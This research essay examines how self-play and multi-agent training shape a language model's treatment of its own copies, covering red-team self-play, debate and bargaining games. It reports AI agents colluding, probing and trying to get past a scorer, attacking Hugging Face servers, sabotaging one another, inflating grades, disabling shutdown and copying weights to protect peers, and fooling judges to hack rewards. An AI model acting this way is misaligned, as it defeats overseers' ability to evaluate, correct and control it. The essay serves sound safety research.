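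Both roles can also earn reward for correct format, and the attacker can earn more for keeping the intent of the original request, so the total is not constant. But each player's extra reward depends only on its own output, like the deduction for effort in Hwang and Rey-Bellet's contests. Neither copy can therefore raise the other's extra reward, and the game is still strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one.

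The design is appealing because of a theorem about a simplified version of the game, in which the defender gets a negative reward for an unsafe reply and exactly zero for a refusal. The theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible request. The defender can always refuse, so its expected reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some request drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send only that request and push the defender's expected reward below zero. The attacker would gain by changing its strategy, so the pair would not have been at an equilibrium.

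This all depends on reaching the equilibrium and on the classifier being right. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that even at an equilibrium, the defender may refuse everything. Suppose the defender gets −1 for answering a harmful request and 0.5 for answering a harmless one, and the attacker sends only harmful requests. A defender that refuses everything gets 0, the most it can get against this attacker. The attacker can't do better either, since every request gets the same refusal. A defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones also gets 0 against this attacker and also forms an equilibrium with it.

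The two defenders behave very differently with ordinary users, but this difference doesn't affect the reward because the attacker never sends a harmless request. Training doesn't correct a weight on the copy's reward for much the same reason.

Self-RedTeam avoids the worst of this by starting half its games from harmless requests and rewarding the attacker for keeping them harmless. On a standard test of whether models answer harmless questions, compliance fell slightly after training, from 96.0% to 93.2% at 3 billion parameters, from 91.2% to 88.8% at 7 billion and from 98.4% to 96.8% at 14 billion.

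### What sharing weights does to the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues also object to sharing weights between the two roles. They argue that one network can't become a strong attacker and a strong defender at once because the updates for the two roles conflict, and they raise the possibility of "implicit coordination or collusion between roles". They instead freeze the original model and train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each role.

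They then had both kinds of attacker try to get harmful help from the same untrained models, with 100 requests per test and GPT-5.4 as judge. At 3 billion parameters, the shared-weight attacker succeeded 18% of the time and the attacker with its own adapter 35%. At 7 billion, they succeeded 9% and 24% of the time. Each gap is nearly three standard errors, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it, though a second training run could produce a somewhat different attacker. When the two methods' models faced each other, shared-weight attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, and adapter attackers 17% and 18%.

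The advantage of separate adapters is less clear for the defender. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got through on WildJailBreak, a standard set of adversarial requests.

| Model size | Before training | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7 billion | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14 billion | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

At 3 billion parameters, separate adapters gave the safer model on all five tests of this kind. At 14 billion, shared weights did better on four of the five. This may be because a larger network has more room to keep two roles apart.

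The comparison also changes both whether the roles share weights and how much of the network is trained. Self-RedTeam adjusts every weight in the network, while the adapters leave the original model untouched and add about 1% to 3% more weights. Full retraining might weaken a small attacker even if the defender had a network of its own. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much of the difference comes from sharing weights.

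### The arithmetic of a shared update

La Malfa and colleagues support their argument with a formula for the combined update, their Equation 1. They present it as the sum of the gradients of the two roles' objectives, but it is gA + gD. Here gA is the change in the weights that would make the attacker's own moves more successful with the defender held fixed, and gD is the corresponding change for the defender's own moves with the attacker held fixed.

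Those full gradients would cancel, because the two rewards are opposites and any change that raises one lowers the other equally. The attacker's result depends on the defender's moves as well as its own, and both come from the same weights, so the attacker's full gradient is gA − gD and the defender's is gD − gA. Li and colleagues give the same reason for treating each seat separately in GAMESMITH, where the opponent is a copy through which no gradient passes. Equation 1 therefore describes training correctly only if each role's gradient covers just that role's own moves.

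A second formula in the paper has the same problem. It gives the effect of a defender update on the attacker's objective as the inner product of the two gradients, and La Malfa and colleagues conclude that one update can benefit both roles when the gradients point the same way. This can't happen with full gradients, which always point in exactly opposite directions.

With own-move gradients, the effect of a combined update of size η is easy to work out. To first order, the attacker's result against the updated defender changes by

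η(gA − gD)·(gA + gD) = η(|gA|² − |gD|²).

The attacker improves relative to the defender if its gradient is larger, and worsens if the defender's is larger. The inner product gA·gD, which measures whether the two roles' gradients push the weights in similar directions, cancels out.

The effect of sharing weights reappears when each role faces a fixed opponent. Against a frozen defender, the attacker improves by η(|gA|² + gA·gD), and against a frozen attacker, the defender improves by η(|gD|² + gA·gD). Suppose there are only two weights, with gA = (2, −1) and gD = (−1, 2). Each squared length is 5 and the inner product is −4, so each role improves by η, compared with 5η if the roles had separate weights. The score between the updated attacker and defender is unchanged with either shared or separate weights.

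This is interference, which occurs when the two roles need conflicting changes to the weights they share. Because it slows both roles equally, it can show up in tests against an outside opponent but not in matches between them. The figures of 18% and 9% against the untrained models are therefore more informative than any self-play result.

La Malfa and colleagues also argue from the signs of the updates. When the defender resists, training makes the failed attack less likely, and they interpret this as the model avoiding requests it can already handle. But an attacker with its own weights would also abandon attacks that fail. The two roles interfere with each other only to the extent that gA·gD is negative, so measuring it during training would test their account directly.

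Collusion would mean that the attacker held back because it, or the pair, gained something by doing so. The evidence points away from this, because the shared-weight attackers were also weak against the untrained models, which had no part in the training game. An attacker holding back against its own defender should have done better against other models. This test is imperfect because the untrained model is the network's own starting point and may closely resemble it. A better test would compare the attacker's success against its own defender with its success against an equally resistant model from another developer.

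A possibility between the two is that training the defender to avoid harmful text made the whole network reluctant to produce anything connected with harm, including attacks. The attacker would then be weaker against everyone because the model's inclinations had changed, but this still wouldn't involve any regard for the copy.

### Bargaining with a copy

Zero-sum games don't show how a model would treat its copy when both could gain, so experiments with other payoffs are more informative. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players split five to seven items (books, hats and balls), which each player values differently. After talking, each privately claims items. If the claims don't add up to exactly the available items, both score zero.

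Liao and colleagues rewarded each player with its own points plus λ times the other's, so λ is in effect an opponent weight that the designers build into the reward. They set λ to 1 for a fully cooperative game, 0 for the ordinary game and −1 for a strictly competitive one. GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each of ten rounds, and after each round they fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average.

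With λ = 0, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against its copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. With λ = 1, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with its copy and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. Most of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often. In the ordinary game, the share of self-play games that ended in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. When Liao and colleagues excluded failed negotiations, scores with people no longer rose with further training. The model also became more truthful. The share of messages that misstated its values, proposed impossible splits or contradicted an agreement fell from 27% to 6%, although the reward included no term for honesty.

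Under strict competition, the model reached more and more agreements with its copy but didn't improve against GPT-4. In preliminary trials, it failed to reach agreement with people in about 95% of games. The cause was an unusual convention in which the model's claim listed what the *other* player should receive.

Suppose there are three hats, and the two players agree on two for the first and one for the second. Normally they submit 2 and 1, which adds up to 3. Two copies that follow the inverted convention submit 1 and 2, which also adds up to 3, so the deal is valid, although each gets the other's share. If the first player inverts its claim and the second is a person who doesn't, they submit 1 and 1, which adds up to 2, and both score nothing.

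This is a clear case of a shared habit in a language model. The convention works only because both players have the same weights. The copies agreed more and more often, under a reward that set them against each other, only because they had picked up the same mistake, though an observer might suspect that they were cooperating. Liao and colleagues attribute the mistake to a shortage of examples. Few competitive games ended in a valid deal, so a handful of odd ones could dominate the training data.

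The training signal wasn't strictly competitive either. Positive scores were so rare that Liao and colleagues also kept zero-scoring games that ended in a valid agreement. A failed negotiation also scores zero, so the filter selected for agreement even when it didn't raise the score, and the copies could reach agreement only together.

The prompt for the ordinary game describes the opponent only as "another player", so a model trained this way learns how to treat a partner it knows nothing about. How it would treat a partner it knew to be its copy may depend as much on the text it was trained on about such cases as on the games.

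### Greed towards a copy

Liao and colleagues' ordinary game rewards agreement because nobody scores without a deal. Results differ when each player can gain without the other's consent. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on three such games, none of them zero-sum. One set of weights played both sides, as in SPIRAL, and each side earned only its own points.

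The simplest of the three games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the labels changed so that the models wouldn't recognize it. Each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. At the start, every model averaged more than the 1 point that constant defection earns, but by the end all of them had drifted to defection. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games.

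These results put an upper limit on how much the trained models valued their copies' points, judging by their behaviour. When the partner defects, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 4, which is worthwhile if the opponent weight w is above 1/4. A model that keeps defecting against a defecting copy is therefore acting as if w were below 1/4.

Another of the games, Trust-and-Split, gives a tighter limit. The players divide ten coins, worth 1 point each to one player and 10 each to the other. They exchange one message, and then each claims a number of coins. Piche and colleagues found that the trained models told each other honestly which player valued the coins more, but then both claimed all ten, in which case the game splits the coins evenly. The player with the lower value could have claimed none, which would have lost it 5 points and given its copy 50 more. A player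 that put a weight above 0.1 on its copy's points would have done so.

None of these games lets a player give up points to make its copy lose points, so they don't separate indifference from spite. The models may also have learned a simple rule of claiming everything, which would look the same. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that training can remove generosity between copies of a language model. Piche and colleagues' games work like the gift games that seemed a possible remedy for agents trained in mazes, in that a generous player loses reward and training corrects the generosity. When Piche and colleagues instead gave each side the sum of both scores, the models learned to cooperate fully with their copies, and greedy models then exploited them.

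Cooperation with a copy doesn't require a motive to help it, either. In a third version, Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment, which adjusts each player's learning to account for how its moves affect the other player's incentives. It gives extra credit to moves that benefit the opponent after the player has been doing well. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models learned to cooperate until the other player defected and then to defect in return. They did well with their copies and with unconditional cooperators, and lost little to defectors. Each model's objective was still its own long-run score, but an observer who saw only two copies cooperating could easily mistake their behavior for the result of a positive opponent weight.

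### Whether zero-sum play has the same effect

Piche and colleagues' result doesn't carry over to constant-sum training, because games like tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker lack the pressure that made their models greedy. By this reasoning, SPIRAL would not change any cooperative tendency the original model had.

However, ways of reasoning spread from Kuhn poker to mathematics in Liu and colleagues' models, even though the training did not reward that transfer. Hundreds of steps of trying to beat another player might similarly make a language model more inclined to treat any other player as a rival, because it already associates competition with hostility. That could reduce a positive weight to zero or make it negative.

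None of these studies settles the question, because none measures how a model trained only on zero-sum games treats a copy of itself that it could help or harm. SPIRAL tested reasoning and playing strength, as did Li and colleagues. La Malfa and colleagues tested attack and defence. Liao and colleagues trained models under strict competition but tested them only on the same competitive game.

The experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could take a model before and after training on SPIRAL's games and have it play gift games, along with versions in which it can give up points to make the other player lose some. The prompt would describe the other player as a copy, an unrelated model or a person, depending on the trial. The researcher would also need a second model trained for just as long on single-player puzzles, because any reinforcement learning might make a model focus more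 on its own score. If the model trained on games gave less than the one trained on puzzles, the difference would come from having had an opponent. If the two gave equally, the competition would have had no visible effect on how the model values a copy.

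## Copies that helped one another without being rewarded for it

Copies of a language model have already had the chance to help one another when it hurt their own results, though nobody planned this as an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt.

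*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The three analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, so most were copies of one another. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

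### Help among agents with different tasks

The agents that used the message board were mostly stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The board began when an agent with an apparently impossible task asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

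The agents soon worked out the correct answers by a shortcut, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer found that way. Many of them therefore wanted to learn how the scoring worked and how to get past it. In fact, the scorer checked only the answers, so they could have passed by submitting them.

One agent's pass took nothing away from another's, and a discovery by one could help them all, so they shared a kind of goal that a constant-sum reward rules out. About 700 agents joined the biggest joint project, an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of them hoped to find information about the scorer there.

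The agents divided up the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agent that started the board, whose computing budget was running low, passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more budget left. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents using others' discoveries without contributing. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to wait. A few refused to take part, and one called the board's activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

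### Giving up a score for the group

An agent loses very little by sharing a discovery, but some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. In one kind, an agent left behind a small program that would send a report to the board when the scorer started. The agent would have stopped running by then, so it could not use the report, and a fault in the program might make the agent fail. One agent noted in its reasoning that this would be altruistic.

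Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others with little budget left and pressing them to volunteer. One recruit had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly end its chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the answer by the shortcut, and that the result would save hundreds. The recruit wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead.

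Not every agent put the group first. The agent that thought of the reporting program deleted it minutes before handing in its answer. It had estimated that its experiment would help only if the group's existing method failed, which it thought less than 5% likely, and that the risk to its own run might be above 20%.

People argued afterwards about whether the volunteers had sacrificed anything, since many of the volunteers believed they would fail anyway. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks some of them did make a sacrifice, and quotes the reluctant recruit as evidence. But in the same passage of reasoning, the recruit mentions that its earlier mistake had lowered the value of its own run. Patel also points out that agents that thought they were doomed helped their peers when they could have tried to tell a human, which is harder to dismiss. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents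 that considered alerting anyone, and none that did.

The size of the sacrifice matters for what it implies about motives. As in the gift game, giving up a points so that others gain b is worthwhile if the opponent weight w is above a/b. Counting each pass as one point, and using made-up chances, the agents would have needed these weights:

| Own chance of passing, given up | Extra passes expected among others | Weight needed |
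|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | anything above 0 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 200 | 0.0025 |

An agent that trusted the recruiter's claim about saving hundreds could be almost entirely selfish and still volunteer. The greedy models that Piche and colleagues trained on individual reward acted as if w were below 0.1, and many values below 0.1 would still justify a sacrifice of this kind. An agent that thought its own chance was zero had no reason to refuse, even with w = 0.

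### What the stated reasons are worth

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons, often more than one each, that 100 agents gave for joining the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour. Nearly all (97) wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. Most of the cooperation in that project could therefore have been selfish, though the selfish reasons may not have been what drove it.

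These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting. It had taken part in the incident, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading. They did not have time to check the categories closely. They also could not run the internal research model, so they could not test, for example, how it would have behaved if nobody had pressed it to volunteer.

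An accurate record of what the agents wrote may still not explain what they did. Rao argues in *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* that a story can be necessary to an agent's behaviour and still be a false account of why the behaviour works. An agent that writes about "the collective" may be repeating a way of talking that kept it on a useful course in training. Those words would help cause its next action without showing that it valued the others' success.

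### Where the cooperation could have come from

OpenAI attributes the cooperation to earlier training. It trains its models to split work among several agents, which exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rare cases in training where agents without this tool found other ways to communicate. Often one agent had left itself a note in a shared system, and another found it and realised that other agents were present. OpenAI thinks the agents first generalized from training with the tool, where cooperating was useful, and that further training then reinforced the behaviour. In one of the runs that produced the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

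Rewarding agents for scoring explains why they looked for one another and asked for help. In May, while the internal model was still in training, an agent had left a note asking for a missing file. If an agent got what it needed by asking and then scored, the update would make asking more likely. It is harder to see how the same reward led agents to sacrifice their own runs. If the algorithm credits each run only with its own score, as in ordinary self-play, an agent that answers a question gets no reward for it unless help comes back before its run ends. An agent that wrecks its own run gets a low score, and training makes that behavior less likely.

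A hypothesis on the forum LessWrong would fill this gap. Suppose OpenAI had trained agents in groups of five and rewarded each one with the group's total number of correct answers. An agent that gives up its own answer so that two others can find theirs raises the total by one, and so raises its own reward. Training would then reinforce the sacrifice, and the habit might persist in a test where the agents don't share a score. The hypothesis draws on kin selection, in which evolution can favour animals that help their relatives. Such a reward has the same effect as the opponent weight of 1 that Liao and colleagues used in their cooperative negotiation game.

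There is only circumstantial evidence for this. OpenAI shared rewards among allies in Dota 2, but it has not said that it did so for this model, and Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training. The hypothesis also requires each agent to have had its own score to lose. A helper that only carries out part of another agent's task has no score of its own, so training it would not teach it to give one up.

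Critics on the same forum suggested a simpler mechanism. A helper that earns reward when its coordinator succeeds may learn to follow any instruction from another agent. Following instructions would be a proxy for the real task, as running right was a proxy for reaching the coin in CoinRun. Such an agent could ruin its own run because another agent told it to, without weighing anyone's interests.

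If group reward taught the agents to value the group's total reward, they should be more willing to sacrifice when they expect the others to gain more. If they learned to follow instructions, their willingness should depend on who is asking and how insistently. There is evidence for both. Several experiments that required sacrifice followed an assignment or heavy pressure, and OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought an action was unauthorized, then continued when another agent wrote "GO" and set a deadline. But agents began leaving the reporting programs without being assigned to, and the agent that deleted its program had weighed the benefit against the risk. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which would help only if instructions were a large part of the cause.

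*Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* argues that agents need neither goodwill nor obedience to sacrifice themselves, because each would have gained by committing to the scheme in advance. Suppose ten agents each have a 20% chance of passing, and one of them can run an experiment that ruins its own run but raises the other nine agents' chances to 50%. Before the agents know which of them will run the experiment, each has a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance of passing under the scheme, compared with 20% without it.

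The difficulty is that the volunteer, once chosen, can keep its 20% by backing out, and nothing in the incident forced it to keep its word. One commenter pointed out that in training, agents that supported the scheme and then backed out would score higher than those that went through with it. Another replied that common reinforcement learning methods tend to teach agents to consider only the effects of their own actions. The essay's author then withdrew the claim that training would straightforwardly produce sacrifice, and called the episode "a bit mysterious".

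Ordinary exchange is a more modest version of the idea, and it explains much of the sharing, though not why an agent would end its own run. OpenAI reports that agents offered their expertise in return for help elsewhere. One agent reasoned that helping a peer would not advance its own task but might give the peer time to find a method they could all use.

It may also have mattered that the agents were copies. *Liquid intelligence* discusses the argument that an agent facing an exact copy of itself has a reason to cooperate, because the copy is likely to make the same choice. This can't fully explain the cooperation, since two different models worked together on the board. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues quote also show little sign that agents reasoned about having the same weights. The agents wrote about peers, fairness, and the value of the results.

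Several of these explanations could be true at once, and settling between them would require experiments on the model that caused the incident. The test gave no agent any credit for another's success, yet agents helped one another, sometimes knowingly to their own disadvantage. Whichever explanations are right, a network's behaviour towards its copies can depart from what the current episode rewards, and it can come from training on something else.

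The incident is much less informative about what zero-sum training does. Before the test, these agents had learned from human text and many other tasks, including collaborative ones, and nothing suggests that zero-sum games were an important part of their training. If they had been trained to compete with one another for scores, the incident might have been evidence that competition leaves the willingness to help intact. As it is, we can't tell from it whether such training would have reduced that willingness.

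### Copies at cross purposes

Copies of other models have treated one another much worse. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of the same model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, at first without knowing about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' programs.

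How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Over 120 runs with each model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Some agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. Even then, one agent acted partly out of self-interest, looking for a test that would seem neutral but that its own language would probably win.

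Only one language could win, so the fighting alone is poor evidence of how the copies felt about one another. An agent that placed a moderate positive weight on the others' success would still have fought for its own assignment, just as it would have tried to win at chess. The sabotage is evidence against any strong attachment to copies, since it could have left all three with a program that didn't work. But the agents didn't know the others were copies, and had encountered them as strangers interfering with their work.

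A task that required agents to cooperate gives a fairer comparison with the OpenAI agents. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together and gave them a forum. The older models made conflicting changes, many of which the groups abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not come automatically with greater intelligence. That makes it more likely that something in OpenAI's training made its agents eager to work together, although the two companies' models, tasks and instructions also differed.

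Anthropic's agents cooperated readily when it was profitable. In a pricing game, between three and eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny. High prices benefit every seller, so the agents could do this without any regard for one another, as long as they could see what was profitable. Being alike did not lead the agents to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which left them all worse off.

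This similarity between copies also affects how to interpret the numbers from the OpenAI incident. Copies in similar situations tend to do similar things. Anthropic found that in one early run, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on OpenAI's message board joined the Hugging Face attack, but they did not make hundreds of independent decisions to help. A large part of the participation may have come from one disposition, repeated in every copy that came across the same messages.

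### Protecting other models

Experiments on whether models protect one another come closer to testing attitudes directly. Potter and colleagues (2026) asked a model to grade another AI agent, warning that a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown, or put the model in charge of files that included the other agent's weights. Some models inflated the grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to a safe place. They did so more often when the record showed that the other agent had been a good partner.

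*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five models. The effect of a good history appeared in most scenarios, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. Another version of the test replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference between how far they went to protect the employee and how far they went to protect the AI agent.

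That is evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs, at least in these models. It fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which a network could learn from human writing. However, the comparison varied the other party's record and whether it was a person, and did not test whether a model would do more for an agent it knew shared its weights.

The replication also followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through the later stages of its training. The rates of the four kinds of protective behaviour added up to 16.3% after the model had learned from example answers, 17.5% after it had trained on preferences between answers, and 15.1% in the finished version. The model became less likely to copy weights and more likely to behave well only when observed. The final stage neither created nor removed the overall tendency. As with the other results, an AI judge scored part of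 the behaviour, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand.

### Brothers in a fig

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that natural selection can favour an act that leaves an animal with c fewer offspring and a relative with b more if r·b > c, where r measures how closely the two are related. For full brothers r is 1/2, so selection can favour giving up one offspring if a brother gains more than two. Relatedness plays the same role in kin selection as the opponent weight does in the gift game. We would therefore expect animals to fight their brothers less fiercely than they fight strangers.

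West, Murray and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Testing Hamilton's rule with competition between relatives*, a comparison of fig wasp species whose males compete for females inside the fig where they hatch. Males fought no less in species where rivals were more closely related, but they fought less where more females were available. This is because brothers in one fig compete for the same females. If a male gives up one mating and a brother gains three, the other two come from the remaining males. If those are brothers too, the total benefit is −1 + 3/2 − 2/2 = −1/2. In general it is −c(1 − r), where c is the number of matings he gives up and r is relatedness, and this is negative for any r below 1. The same arithmetic applies in a constant-sum game, where a player with any weight below 1 on its copy's points still plays to win. The fighting reflects what the males are competing for, so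 it doesn't show that they would treat a brother like a stranger when his gain took nothing from the family.

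## Zero-sum reward as a safeguard for myopic agents

One well-known proposal for supervising AI depends on copies of an agent competing hard against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents by self-play to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The contest is zero-sum, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

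### Why debate needs opponents

An opponent lets a judge check claims that the judge could not check alone. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all. But Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. The other debater, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob points to a wrong count again. After about ten rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that last number is prime.

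Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE by hearing a debate between perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They hope people can judge debates about ordinary questions in a similar way. This depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

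If Bob doesn't challenge Alice's claim, the judge sees only a plausible number. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, which would make the game nonzero-sum. But nobody has a definition of honesty to start from, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. A zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to expose Alice's lies. They also argue that letting debaters use information from past debates would not change optimal play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a strategy that treats each debate separately does at least as well.

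*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a similar justification for training by self-play. If the judge accepts the first debater's answer with probability P, the debaters' payoffs are P and 1 − P. When the answer is correct, the first debater has a strategy that requires limited computation and guarantees a certain payoff whatever the other debater does.

### What Shah and Hubinger disagreed about

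These arguments describe the best possible play, which training may not reach. Safety researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discussed this in the comments on Hubinger's post *AI safety via market making*. The post proposes an alternative to debate in which one model predicts what a person will end up believing about a question. A second model shows the person arguments and earns reward for moving their opinion away from the prediction. The two repeat this until the prediction stops changing.

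Shah objected that the second model gets no reward once the first model predicts correctly from the start, so it would do better to withhold information some of the time. Training might then never settle on the truth. Shah thought debate was safer in this respect because self-play provably converges to the Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game. The comparison assumed unlimited data, network capacity and exploration.

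Real training has none of these. Irving and colleagues wrote that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. They worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose for a while to a version that has gone back to lying. KataGo's weakness with large rings of stones shows that self-play can stop well short of equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that even if a judge can provably certify an answer, training may not be able to teach a model to find it.

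Even guaranteed convergence wouldn't show what motivates the debaters, because a constant-sum game has the same equilibria for any weight below 1 that players put on their opponent's reward. Hubinger addressed motives in a reply to Shah, arguing that withholding information is non-myopic because a properly myopic model would take the other model's behaviour as given and choose its best action now. In Hubinger's view, rewarding only the current step during training is a good start because it removes incentives against myopia, but guaranteeing myopia would take a further constraint that selects for it. Hubinger suggested having an overseer inspect the model's internal workings, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work.

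According to Hubinger's post, debate "basically requires" debaters that care only about the current episode. Any other debater would try to maximize its reward over all debates, and might deceive its trainers so it could act differently once deployed. But once a model plans several steps ahead, it is hard to tell whether its planning stops at the end of the episode. Hubinger preferred market making partly because its models need not plan ahead at all, and detecting any planning should be easier than measuring how far it extends.

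### How trained debaters behave

When debate was first proposed, language models were too weak to test it, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random, and the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the six pixels were chosen in debate. The debaters were search programs with no training, so the result is only weak evidence about what self-play does to a network.

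In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions, and half the time the assigned answer was wrong. A newer experiment comes closer to the original proposal because the model chooses its own answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. The same weights play both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A smaller Gemini model then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward is the fraction r of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

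The baseline was the same model trained with the judge but no critic. It soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. It did so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers, a rough upper limit, reached 77.3%.

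Early in training, Bob frequently conceded that Alice was right. This isn't evidence of collusion, because Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions. The reward favoured attacking every solution, and late in training Bob rarely conceded. A second version of the instructions, which told Bob never to suggest that a solution was correct, led to the same behaviour.

In a closer test of collusion, Alice was told to give wrong answers, and Bob was told to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. At first, Bob often missed blatant errors or accepted openly flawed mathematics. Alice then learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, and reached about the same peak accuracy as without them. With a weakened judge, Bob ended up inventing errors. That does not prove that a zero-sum reward breaks up collusion, because most of Alice's answers were right by then, so Bob's instructions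 and its reward both favoured attack. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, and a model told to mislead may be easier to correct than one that has acquired that goal in training.

The more serious problem was excessive aggression. With no limit on the length of its criticism, Bob wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues capped the criticism at 50 to 150 words. Even with this cap, Bob invented quotations and made its claims in capital letters when the judge was weakened.

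They also discuss a concurrent experiment with smaller models, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic won with spurious objections. In some of those runs, the critic told the judge in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the last turn. A reader who saw only the first turn would think the critic was sparing its copy, but the early concession was a way of winning.

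Other debate experiments can't show whether debaters would go easy on each other, because their rules forbid it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions assign each debater a side, make winning the primary objective, and prohibit conceding.

### What the reward covers

Suppose two copies of a debater have each spotted a flaw in the other's answer, and each can expose the flaw or keep quiet. If only one speaks up, it gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. If both speak up or both keep quiet, each gets 0.5 on average. Whatever its copy does, a debater gets 0.5 more by exposing the flaw, so training favours exposing it. Within a match, then, a player with a constant-sum reward never gains by helping its copy win.

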